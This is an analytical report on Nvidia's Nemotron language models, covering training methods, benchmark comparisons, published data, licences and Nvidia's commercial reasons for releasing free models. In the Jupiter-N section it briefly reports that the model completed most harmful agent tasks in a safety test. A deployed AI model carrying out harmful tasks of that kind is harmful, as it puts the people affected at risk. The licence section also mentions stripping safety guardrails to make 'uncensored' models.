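Ultra does more computation per token than GLM, Kimi or Qwen, which have 40 billion, 32 billion and 17 billion active parameters respectively. But when a model generates answers for many users at once, the processors spend most of their time reading parameters from memory. Together, the users' tokens need nearly all the experts, so total size matters more than active size. Ultra has 1.39 times as many parameters to read as Qwen, but its Mamba layers more than make up for that in long answers.

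Ultra was slower than Qwen with 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. A model processes prompt tokens together, so computation becomes the bottleneck when the prompt is long, and Ultra needs about 3.2 times as much computation as Qwen. Agents often read long files and write short commands, so a company can't assume that Ultra will be faster for its agents.

Independent tests at release put Ultra below the best Chinese models in accuracy but well ahead in speed. According to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, the four-bit version scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and the 16-bit version 48.2. Ultra was the highest-ranked open-weight model from an American developer, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39.2, but it ranked below the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 53.9. Hosting companies ran Ultra at an average of about 183 tokens per second, roughly three times as fast as Kimi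 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. These speeds are for a single user, so they aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's figures for total output.

### Training the 3.5 models with larger teachers

Nvidia started the main 3.5 models from the parameters of Nemotron 3 models instead of pretraining them from scratch. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, starts from Nemotron 3 Nano, and Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October, starts from Nemotron 3 Super. The 3.5 generation also includes the two Bolt models for local machines and Decision, the small model for sorting requests.

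Lightning and Super each trained for one trillion tokens with the next larger Nemotron 3 base model as a teacher, which was Super for Lightning and Ultra for the new Super. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that, at every position in the text, Lightning learned from the teacher's 128 highest token probabilities, plus the combined probability of all other tokens. Matching these probabilities made up 90% of the loss. The other 10% came from ordinary next-token training, which gave the model some practice with rare tokens outside the teacher's top 128. Nvidia began with a very low learning rate to keep the model from losing what it had already learned.

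The extra trillion tokens changed Lightning's base model surprisingly little. It scored 78.6% on MMLU, the same as Nano's released base; 67.5% on MMLU-Pro, up from 65.1%; and 76.9% in Python, down from 78.1%. The finished model improved much more. It scored 52.2% on software repair, compared with Nano's 38.8%, and 52.4% on questions about several long documents, compared with 35.9%. The test settings aren't identical, but newer post-training data seem to explain more of Lightning's progress than the larger teacher does.

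Super had several more training stages. Nvidia first trained it on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them in Indian languages, which raised its scores on five tests in those languages by 5 to 10 points. It then extended the context to a million tokens and trained the model on software projects.

### Losing and recovering long context

After training on 35 billion tokens of long texts, mostly to practise with million-token sequences, Super scored 79.9% on RULER at that length. The software stage then used 65.4 billion tokens of GitHub issues and their fixes, whole code repositories, records of agents at work and similar material. Its sequences had at most 256,000 tokens, and only 5% of its data came from the long-context stage. By the end of the software stage, Super's RULER score at a million tokens had fallen to 33.5%.

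Nvidia raised the score to 81.0% by repeating the long-context training for another 9 billion tokens. This took about a quarter as many tokens as the original stage, so the model had probably kept most of what it had learned about long texts. Nvidia doesn't isolate the cause of the drop. The shorter sequences are the most likely explanation, but the software stage also used about twice the final pretraining learning rate.

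Again, a high RULER score didn't come with strong reasoning over several documents. On AA-LCR, the finished Super scored 68.6%, below Ultra's 75.2% and below all five other open models in Nvidia's comparison. But it came first, with 89.7%, at tracing connections through a long list of links. Nvidia had added similar synthetic exercises to the fine-tuning data.

The software stage still helped. Nvidia fine-tuned two versions of Super in the same way, one with the software stage and one without. On SWE-bench Pro they scored about the same, 51.7% and 52.1%. But when Nvidia connected them to five less familiar coding programs, which let a model open files and run commands, the version with the software stage scored 8.6 points higher on average on SWE-bench Verified. With OpenAI's Codex, it scored 61.8%, compared with 48.4% for the version without.

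### More careful distillation

Super then went through supervised fine-tuning, which also taught it to read images and video, followed by mixed reinforcement learning and MOPD. Lightning's post-training was one round of text-only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without MOPD.

Nvidia now trained its teacher model for agent work on complete tasks of up to two hours instead of single steps. It also split distillation into two stages, because some skills peaked within a few training steps and then declined, while others improved slowly. Nvidia used the agent and reasoning teachers mainly in the first stage. In the second, it relied on chat and vision teachers and used a frozen copy of the student to limit the loss of earlier gains.

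In the later stage, Nvidia also softened the corrections by comparing the student with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. For the action "submit" in the earlier example, the mixture's probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41. The advantage becomes log (0.41/0.5) = −0.20 instead of −2.30. No matter how low the teacher's probability for a token is, the advantage can't fall below log 0.8 = −0.22, so a few tokens with much lower probabilities under the teacher than under the student can't dominate the training.

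### How 3.5 Super compares

Nvidia's headline result is Super's 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, compared with 49.66% for Ultra. Super has about 4.6 times fewer active parameters, so matching Ultra here is an achievement. The lead is about 15 of 731 tasks, and Nvidia puts the usual variation between runs at about one point. Ultra stayed ahead on the other two software tests, SWE-Bench Verified and a multilingual version. Super's score also depends on the coding program used. In a separate trial of six programs with their standard settings, its best score on SWE-bench Pro was 49.45%.

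The newer Chinese models were well ahead of both (in per cent):

| Test | 3.5 Super | Ultra | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 51.8 | 49.7 | 45.6 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 60.7 | 54.8 | 48.7 | 85.8 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
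| BrowseComp (web searches) | 78.9 | 67.9 | 58.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 73.2 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 89.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 91.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 70.9 | 82.9 | 67.6 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 57.7 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions in many languages) | 76.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 83.0 |

Super is better than Ultra at command-line work and web search, but clearly worse at following precise instructions and at customer service. When Nvidia had five copies of Super work on each Terminal-Bench task and had Super choose the best result, its score rose from 62.7% to 71.9%, at more than five times the cost. The higher score is still below those of all three newer Chinese models in the table.

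Super's main attraction is its speed. In a simulated 20-turn agent session, with every user receiving at least 50 tokens per second, Nvidia measured 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5 122B and 1.90 times that of the newer and much more accurate Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. Both figures are for the four-bit version of Super, which was 2.43 times as fast as the 16-bit version. The 16-bit version would therefore have been slightly slower than Qwen3.5 in this test. Nvidia also measured the processor time that several models, all in four-bit formats, needed to finish all the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and found a substantial advantage for Super. This second test is better evidence of lower costs because it also reflects answer length.

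Human judges see a smaller gap between Nvidia and its Chinese competitors than these tests suggest. On Text Arena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Ultra had a rating of 1426 in October 2026, after a correction for style. The new Super had a preliminary rating of 1420, within the margin of error of Ultra's. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 1436 and GLM-5.3 Flash had 1474. GLM's 48-point lead means it would win about 57% of votes against Ultra. Google's much smaller Gemma 4 26B had 1438, so Ultra had probably also lost its lead among American open-weight models, at least in chat. In a version of the ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, Ultra fell to 1386 while Super rose to 1441, about level with GLM. But Super's rating came from only 2,328 votes and had a margin of error of 20 points.

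## What Nvidia published and what it took from other models

Anyone can download the weights of Ultra's strongest Chinese rivals, but their developers publish far less training material than Nvidia does. Nvidia has released most of the text used to train Nemotron 3, along with many of the tasks and programs it used for post-training. Its dataset lists show that other companies' models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, generated a good part of that text.

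### What an outsider can get

In 2023 Nvidia offered weights and little else. Nvidia's model card for Nemotron-3 8B gives the size of the training data, the number of languages and a few of the sources, but Nvidia didn't publish the dataset itself. Later releases came with more:

| Release | Weights | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Code and training environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
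| Nemotron-3 8B (2023) | Base model and four tuned versions | No | No | General training software |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Base, instruct and reward models | No | HelpSteer2 ratings | Method for generating data |
| Llama Nemotron (2025) | Finished models | No (Meta keeps it private) | Yes | Training software |
| Nano 2 (2025) | Base and finished models | Most | Most | Training software |
| Nemotron 3 (2025–26) | Base, finished and compressed models, some reward models | Most | Most | Recipes, reinforcement learning tasks and environments |

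In August 2026 Nvidia also put five teacher models online without announcing them, according to Nvidia's *LLM Info*.

The largest published dataset is Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's edited copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nvidia removes duplicates, uses classifiers to rate the quality of each page, and has a language model rewrite many of the better ones. The two latest versions total 9.13 trillion tokens, according to Nvidia's model card for Super (2026). With Nvidia's collections of code, maths and specialised text, the main published corpus comes to about 11.1 trillion tokens. That is about 70% of the 15.6 trillion tokens in the 153 training datasets listed on the card. Nvidia pretrained Super on 25 trillion tokens and must have used much of the text more than once.

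Nvidia withholds some data that belongs to others, presumably because it is not allowed to redistribute it. This includes translation records from the company TAUS, programming problems from HackerRank and a database of regulations. Nvidia also keeps some of its own datasets private, such as tasks for software repair and for reinforcement learning on long texts. Users need Nvidia's approval to download the full code, maths and multilingual data. Part of the code collection contains only references to files on GitHub, which users have to fetch themselves, and some of those files will disappear over time.

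Nvidia's developer page says its reports outline "the steps necessary to recreate these models". An outsider could probably use the public material to train a model much like Nano, but not the same one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that during training, Nvidia noticed its quality filter was letting through advertisements and small talk from translated pages. Nvidia filtered the data again before publishing it, removing about 10.6% of the tokens, so the public version is slightly better than the data Nano was trained on. The published base model is also different from the one used to make the finished Nano.

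Computation is a bigger obstacle. Pretraining Nano takes 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token (6 × 3.2 billion × 25 trillion). A thousand H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations per second, would need two weeks. Super would take about four times as long. Some companies could afford that, but for most developers the published weights are a much better starting point.

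### Five sets of licence terms

The terms for using the models have also become looser, though not at every step:

| Licence | Nemotron models | Commercial use | Training other models on the output | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia community licence, 2023 | Nemotron-3 8B | Only with a paid subscription | Not for independent language models | A breach, a lawsuit against Nvidia over the models, or notice from Nvidia |
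| Nvidia Open Model License, 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B, Nemotron 3 Nano | Yes | Yes | Suing anyone over the model; in the 2025 version, also removing guardrails |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | Llama derivatives, alongside Nvidia's terms | Yes, but the very largest companies need Meta's permission | Yes, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | A breach, or suing anyone over Llama or its output |
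| Nemotron Open Model License, December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Super | Yes | Yes | Suing anyone over the model or its output |
| OpenMDW-1.1, May 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 3.5 Lightning | Yes | Yes | Suing anyone over the model, unless they sued first |

In the last four rows, "suing" means claiming in court that the material infringes a copyright or patent (Meta's licence also covers other rights).

Nvidia's community licence (2023) let companies test the models for free. However, Nvidia could end the agreement if the models were no longer commercially viable, and users then had to destroy their copies. A company could use Nemotron's outputs to train another model to imitate it, but the licence classed the new model as a derivative, so the same terms applied.

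Nvidia's Open Model License (2024) dropped both the subscription and the limit on outputs. Without these changes, Nemotron-4 340B would have been of little use for writing training data. By October 2025, Nvidia (2025) had added a clause ending users' rights if they disable or weaken a "safety guardrail" without a similar replacement. Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that Nano came out under this licence. The licence doesn't specify whether a model's trained tendency to refuse requests counts as a guardrail, so anyone who publishes an "uncensored" Nano takes a legal risk.

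Meta's licence also applied to the Nemotron models based on Llama. Anyone distributing one had to pass on the licence, display the words "Built with Llama", follow Meta's acceptable use rules and start the model's name with "Llama". This is why Nvidia used names such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out needed a separate licence from Meta.

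The Nemotron licence of December 2025 is irrevocable and has no guardrail clause. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licence texts, classes it as "permissive" (*NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License*, 2025) and the older licence as "proprietary free" (*NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement 2025*, 2025). LocalGuy's *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*, a short summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that Nvidia switched Super to looser terms only after its release and dropped the duty to give credit. However, the Nemotron licence still requires users to keep attribution notices. In April 2026 Nvidia published a nearly identical text under another confusing name, the Nvidia Open Model Agreement (2026).

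The Nemotron licence is harsher in one respect than Nvidia's earlier open licence. If a newspaper sues a chatbot company because Super reproduced its articles, the newspaper loses the right to use Super. Under OpenMDW, which Nvidia (2026) first used for Ultra and then for *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), people lose their rights only if they sue over the model or the material that comes with it, so the newspaper could probably keep using Ultra if its complaint were only about an output. OpenMDW also makes an exception for people who sue in response to a lawsuit against them, which the Nemotron licence does not.

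### Whether the models are "open source"

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, created the OpenMDW licence with Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*. The licence covers weights, data, documents and software in one short text. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open source, to approve it. Dolan (2026) argued in the foundation's submission, *For Approval*, that ordinary software licences may not clearly cover model weights or outputs.

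Some lawyers on the OSI's mailing list disagreed. OpenMDW makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, objected that no user can do this for a model's training data, and that a licensor could treat the failure as a breach and end the licence. The foundation can reply that the clause only assigns risk, but if so, the wording could be clearer.

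In *For Approval*, Fontana (2026) used Nvidia's document-reading model, Nemotron-Parse-2.0, as his example. Its download includes a general Python script for converting tables. Someone who sues over the model would also lose the right to use the script, even for work unrelated to AI. Fontana thinks this may conflict with the OSI's rule against restricting other software in the same package. Dolan answered critics of the lawsuit clause by pointing to an older OSI-approved licence with a comparable clause. The debate was still going on at the end of August.

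The OSI's separate definition for AI requires more than an open licence. Developers must release the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they don't have to publish data they can't legally share. Stricter critics want developers to publish all the data. Nemotron 3 comes close to the OSI's standard but doesn't meet the stricter one.

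Winkler's *Innovative and almost completely open-source* describes Nano fairly. Drayson's *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) goes too far in calling Super "fully open-source", because Nvidia names its private datasets but does not release them.

Artificial Analysis rates models on its Openness Index, which awards up to 18 points for access to the model and for disclosure of its data and methods, then converts the total to a scale of 100. When the index launched in late 2025, Nano 2 scored 67, while the leader, OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, scored 89. The index is useful for comparing developers, but it doesn't test whether anyone can rebuild a model from what its developer publishes.

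### Who wrote the training text

Nvidia trained the main Nemotron 3 models from scratch, so they contain no parameters from Qwen or DeepSeek, but their training data includes text written by other models. For Nano's new web data, Nvidia took the second-best class of pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl and had Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrite them with five prompts. This produced 2.1 trillion tokens, or about 84% of the 2.5 trillion in the new version of Nemotron-CC. One prompt had Qwen write short questions and answers about a passage. Training on the same facts in several forms gives Nano more to learn from than training on one page repeatedly.

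Most of the facts in rewritten pages still come from the people who wrote the originals, but Qwen contributed much more to the science data. The larger Qwen3-235B was given a passage and generated a graduate-level question inspired by it, then generated the reasoning and answer without access to the passage. Nvidia used 4.3 million of these examples, about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1 generated another 40 billion tokens of solutions to competition maths problems.

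Ultra's training data also included text written by other models. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Qwen models wrote many legal questions and 5.4 million summaries of court cases. In a trial on Nano's design, Nvidia's new legal data raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6% to 74.7%.

The work divides roughly like this:

| Part | Nvidia's work | Contribution from Chinese developers |
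| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Layer layout, LatentMoE | DeepSeek's method for balancing experts |
| Parameters | All trained from scratch | None |
| Pretraining text | Collection, filtering, choice of mixture | Trillions of tokens rewritten or generated by Qwen, solutions by DeepSeek |
| Fine-tuning | Many of the tasks, checks and filters | Solutions by Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi models |
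| Reinforcement learning | Environments and training system | DeepSeek's GRPO, and a Qwen-based reward model for Nano |

Nvidia also used Western models. Microsoft's Phi-4 cleaned up 428 billion tokens of web pages about code, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote many post-training examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 wrote prompts for search training. Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia had built to generate training data, accounts for only a small part of Super's dataset list.

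### How much the borrowing matters

On a favourable reading, Nvidia used Qwen and DeepSeek as tools. Their developers allow others to train on the models' output, Nvidia chose the source material, and programs checked many of the answers. Nemotron's architecture and the speed it brings don't depend on which model wrote the training text. Nvidia has also reduced its reliance on other developers' models in one case by building Ultra's reward model on Ultra itself.

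A sceptic might answer that data is one of the hardest parts of a language model to get right, and that Nvidia got much of it from its competitors. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing strong models, Nvidia would need new teacher models for its next generation. The teacher models' biases may also carry over to Nvidia's models. Nvidia filters out nationalistic answers by searching for keywords and patterns, which catches open propaganda but can easily miss one-sided accounts in neutral language or omitted facts.

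It is fair to call the design and training of these models Nvidia's own, but too strong to call their data independent. Nvidia could probably replace Qwen, because gpt-oss and Phi-4 already do similar jobs in the same pipeline and Nvidia can keep using the text it has. The change might still reduce quality somewhat. Comparing two models trained on the same pages, one using Qwen's rewrites and the other a Western model's, would give a much better idea of how much.

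### Jupiter-N

Drayson, of Locai Labs and University College London, built Jupiter-N by adapting Super for the Welsh language and British users. He also wanted to improve its performance on command-line tasks. He chose Super because he considered it the strongest fully open model of its size, and because public institutions may want to know what data a model was trained on.

To keep Super from losing older skills, Drayson mixed his new material with 15,000 conversations from Nvidia's published post-training data and with answers he generated using Super. He could have generated answers with any open-weight model, but he could reuse the conversations only because Nvidia had released them.

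For the command-line training, he started with 226,000 of Nvidia's recorded examples and kept the 30,000 that Super found least familiar. He had Super write the first 32 tokens of a response to each task and measured its uncertainty at every token as

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of the 20 likeliest tokens, rescaled so that the 20 add up to 1. If Super is certain of one token, H is 0. If it is torn equally between four, H is log 4, or 1.39. The examples with the highest average went into the training set.

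Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight H200s. The results (in per cent):

| Test | Super | Jupiter-N | Difference in questions or tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welsh school science | 54.0 | 72.0 | 9 of 50 |
| Welsh exam questions | 56.0 | 61.25 | 21 of 400 |
| Terminal Bench 2, medium tasks | 43.6 | 52.7 | 5 of 55 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6 | 94.0 | 6 of 1,319 |

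Jupiter-N seems to have kept its maths skills, and the improvement in Welsh is plausible, but the Welsh science and command-line tests are very small. Drayson credits the command-line gain to his selection method but did not compare that method with choosing 30,000 examples at random. With reasoning on, Jupiter-N completed 53.8% of harmful agent tasks, barely less than Super's 55.4%, so an organisation deploying it would need to add its own safeguards first.

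Jupiter-N relies on Qwen too. Some of its Welsh text came from professional translations of laws and parliamentary debates, but Qwen 3.5 translated the 20,000 Welsh chat examples. Qwen3-235B wrote the advice on British customs. People have not evaluated the cultural material and have done little review of the Welsh output.

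## Why Nvidia pays for open models

Nvidia charges nothing for the Nemotron weights, so it has to recover their cost in some other way. On 11 March 2026 WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Company executives confirmed the plan to the magazine, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. The number comes from a financial filing, where it covers more than open-weight models.

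### What the $26 billion is

The figure matches the $26 billion in "cloud service agreement commitments" in Nvidia's report for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025. These are contracts to rent computing power from cloud companies, which Nvidia expected to use "to support our research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own business of renting out computing power. The passage doesn't mention Nemotron or open models.

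Nvidia owed $1 billion of the total in the following quarter, $6 billion in each of fiscal 2027 and 2028, $5 billion in 2029, $4 billion in 2030 and the last $4 billion in 2031 or later. (Its fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2027 covers most of 2026.) Nvidia would owe less if the cloud companies withdrew some of the capacity or sold it to others, as they could do.

*Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* correctly says the money is for cloud contracts that support both research and DGX Cloud, though its headline assigns all of it to open models. The blog post *Nvidia open weight models* more carefully describes the link to open models as WIRED's interpretation, based on its interviews.

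Nvidia's later filings make that interpretation more plausible. In November 2025 Nvidia reported that the commitments had more than doubled in three months, from $12.6 billion to $26 billion. By January 2026 they had reached $27.0 billion, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* gives research and development as their only purpose. In August 2026 Nvidia put them at $29 billion and said they support research on "our open models, such as NVIDIA Nemotron, Cosmos, and GR00T" and on software for self-driving vehicles. The August filing lists another $36 billion of cloud agreements, so the $29 billion may not cover quite the same kinds of contract as the original $26 billion.

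Nvidia has reserved a great deal of computing power, and open models are one of the main uses for it. Nemotron's share is unknown. Cosmos models, which simulate the physical world, GR00T models, which control robots, and self-driving software all need a lot of computation too. The figure also leaves out salaries and any computers Nvidia owns, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on Nemotron's cost.

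Pretraining Ultra cost roughly $14 million, or 0.2% of the $6 billion due in fiscal 2027, if an hour on an H100 costs $3. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which take 4.6 million H100 hours at 400 trillion operations per second. Trial runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning probably cost several times more than the final pretraining run, but even if they cost a hundred times as much, most of that year's money would be left for other work.

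Nvidia can easily afford the full $26 billion. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, so that amount is about 20 days of sales.

### Learning what future hardware needs

Kari Briski, then Nvidia's vice president of generative AI software, told WIRED that the company builds the models partly "to stretch our systems", including storage and networking as well as processors. In the same interview, which The Decoder quotes, she said the work also helps Nvidia plan future hardware.

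The Nemotron reports support Briski quite well. While building Super, Nvidia discovered that some gradients became zero in NVFP4 training and that rounding the Mamba layers' state made answers longer. LatentMoE came from studying memory reads and traffic between processors. A chipmaker could hardly have learned all this from short tests, although Briski's quoted remarks don't include an example of a chip that Nvidia changed as a result.

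Her reason explains why Nvidia trains large models but not why it publishes them, because the company could learn the same things from models it kept private.

### A wider range of customers

Bryan Catanzaro's reason does require Nvidia to publish its models. He told WIRED that it is in Nvidia's interest "to make the ecosystem diverse and strong everywhere". A diverse market has an obvious commercial value for Nvidia. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in that quarter, or 56%. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, which a hospital, a bank or a small AI company is much less likely to do.

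Nvidia's sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. Nemotron should not be given much credit for that growth, because the category includes specialist cloud companies that rent processors to large AI developers. But Nvidia connected the models with sales in its annual report of February 2026, where it said it had sped up its open releases "in support of market development".

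Projects such as Jupiter-N and the Indian-language models built on Nano are the kind of development Catanzaro has in mind. Their developers could have started from Qwen or Gemma instead, so Nvidia probably contributes most when it also publishes the data and training tasks that most other companies keep private.

### Selling more chips when models are free

Economists call two products complements when people use them together. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other usually rises, as cheap printers help to sell ink. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia makes its latest show of support for open source AI* applies this to Nvidia, arguing that a company that pays nothing for its model has more money left for hardware.

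Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a closed model, and the provider spends $400,000 of that on computing power to answer the company's requests. With a free model, the company could spend most of the million on computing power, some of which Nvidia would supply. Part of Nvidia's gain would be offset, because the closed provider would have spent some of the other $600,000 on training new models, often on Nvidia's processors too. The Daily Upside adds that weaker revenue would leave closed developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with less money to design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

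Nvidia also has a defensive reason. In the November 2025 filing that listed the $26 billion, it warned investors that open-source AI "could reduce demand for our products and services" if developers ran it on competitors' platforms. Open models designed around Nvidia's own processors make that less likely.

Efficient models could also hurt sales. If a model produces 2.2 times as many tokens on the same hardware, a customer needs 55% less hardware for the same work. Chip sales then fall unless customers use at least 2.2 times as many tokens. The Daily Upside expects cheaper models to increase total demand for computing. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 while models became more efficient. This fits that view, but the growth had many other causes.

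Nvidia wouldn't have to sell many more chips to cover the cost of the models. At its current gross margin of about 75%, $8 billion of extra sales would cover the $6 billion of cloud rent due in fiscal 2027. That is less than 2% of sales at the current rate of about $463 billion a year. This motive is therefore very plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the published accounts because an effect that small would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

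Cloud companies also spend some of the rent on more Nvidia processors. The separate $36 billion of agreements is designed to work this way, with specialist cloud companies buying Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia promising to rent capacity that they can't sell to others on better terms. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) notes that Nvidia has drawn criticism for similar circular deals, in which it invests in customers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave. Renting is easier to defend than investing in a customer when Nvidia needs the computing power for its own research, but Nvidia is still financing some of the demand for its chips.

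### An American alternative

By early 2026 Meta, whose Llama models Nvidia had once built on, was pulling back from open models. The Decoder reported that Mark Zuckerberg had signalled that Meta's future models might not be fully open. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were much weaker than its paid ones, and Anthropic had no open models. Meanwhile, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers published almost everything they made. IT之家 reported that Briski called open models essential to American leadership when Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 in December.

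If popular open models ran best on Huawei's chips, developers might switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, especially in China. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on chips from Huawei, which is under American sanctions. Other reports contradicted this and described DeepSeek as still training on Nvidia processors after an earlier attempt with Huawei's had failed.

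Nemotron is a real alternative to the best Chinese models, but it is usually somewhat less accurate. Even Ultra scored well below Kimi K2.6 at its release. A government office that can't use Chinese models may accept the lower scores. But The Decoder reports that Western companies hadn't widely adopted Chinese open models and were moving towards closed ones. If so, Nvidia's main competitors for these customers are OpenAI and Anthropic rather than Alibaba.

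The patriotic argument also fits awkwardly with Nvidia's business. Customers based in China and Hong Kong brought in $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, and anyone in China can download Nemotron. Commercial motives seem to explain more. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) connects the December announcements with tighter export controls and falling rental prices for processors in Asia. Nvidia's slogan at GTC Washington was "own your own intelligence", and a company that follows this advice needs hardware to run its models.

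### Lock-in and competition with customers

Critics see the models as a way to tie developers to Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia open weight models* argues that "open" models will get cheaper only for those who accept becoming more dependent on Nvidia's hardware. The Decoder also describes the models as a way to keep developers in Nvidia's ecosystem.

The licences let users run the weights on any company's processors, but users still depend on Nvidia's hardware for speed. Nemotron 3.5 Super needed NVFP4 to run faster than Qwen3.5 122B in Nvidia's agent test, so a company whose chips can't use NVFP4 efficiently has much less reason to choose Nemotron. It could convert the weights to another four-bit format and recover some of the speed, but it would have to do the conversion and testing itself. The critics are right that Nemotron runs best on Nvidia's hardware, but leaving Nvidia is much easier than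 it would be with a closed model, since the company keeps its copy of the weights.

The lock-in concern may become more serious if Nvidia buys Hugging Face, which hosts the models of nearly all of Nvidia's open-weight competitors. In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion, but the deal had not closed by mid-November. The purchase would give a company that sells chips and publishes its own models control of the main place where developers look for alternatives. Nvidia could then, for example, display models that run well on its chips more prominently, though it has not done so.

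The other complaint is that Nvidia competes with its own customers. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* describes the company as building infrastructure to challenge OpenAI directly. But Nvidia also stands to lose a lot if OpenAI fails. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI's data centres in Ohio, and in return the data centres will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively. In November 2025 it had also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. With this much money committed, Nvidia probably doesn't want Nemotron to ruin the developers of closed models, and Nemotron is too far behind their models to do so anyway. Smaller companies that sell open-weight models have more to fear from a free competitor with Nvidia's resources.

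### The Nemotron Coalition

Nvidia has invited some of those smaller companies to work with it. On 16 March 2026, five days after WIRED's report, it launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight founding members and named what it expected from each:

| Member | Business | Expected contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black Forest Labs | Image generation | Handling images and other media |
| Cursor | AI code editor | Coding benchmarks and test data |
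| LangChain | Software for building agents | Tool use and reasoning over long tasks |
| Mistral AI | Open-weight models, from France | Customisable models |
| Perplexity | AI search | Building AI systems |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight models, from the United States | Building open systems |
| Sarvam AI | Models for Indian languages | AI that countries can run in their own languages |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI research and model training | Work on data |

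Cursor's role is the easiest to understand. Programmers use models on real projects in its editor, so Cursor should know where agents fail in practice. Nvidia needs that knowledge for Nemotron because 3.5 Super's results depended heavily on which coding program it worked in. The roles of Perplexity and Reflection are so vague that it would be hard to tell later whether the two companies fulfilled them.

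The coalition's first project is a base model that Nvidia and Mistral are developing together as the foundation for Nemotron 4. The two companies had already made Mistral NeMo together in 2024. Nvidia supplies computing power through DGX Cloud but hasn't disclosed how much. Mistral gets a share in a base model that would be expensive to train alone, but it also helps a company whose free models compete with its own.

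In mid-2026 Nvidia added as partners the French agent developer H Company, South Korea's Naver Cloud, and two American companies that work on open models, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. By December, according to IT之家, the partners also included the data company Databricks and three security companies, CrowdStrike and the two newest members, ReversingLabs and Veracode. Security companies could help train agents that write safer code, but Nvidia hasn't published a breakdown of members' contributions.

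### What Nvidia has promised for Nemotron 4

Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027, will be the first test of what the coalition can produce. In the summary of its 1 December 2026 announcement, Nvidia writes that the model "delivers the highest efficiency in its class" and generates tokens "5x faster with frontier accuracy", as if it were finished. Further down, Nvidia more accurately describes the new architecture as only "slated to deliver" that efficiency, since outsiders cannot yet download the model.

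The summary doesn't include the baseline for the claim that Super is five times as fast. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4*, reports that Super is up to five times as fast as its predecessors on coding, maths and multilingual benchmarks. Five times is therefore the best case, and "predecessors" could mean the Super of March 2026 or the faster 3.5 version of October.

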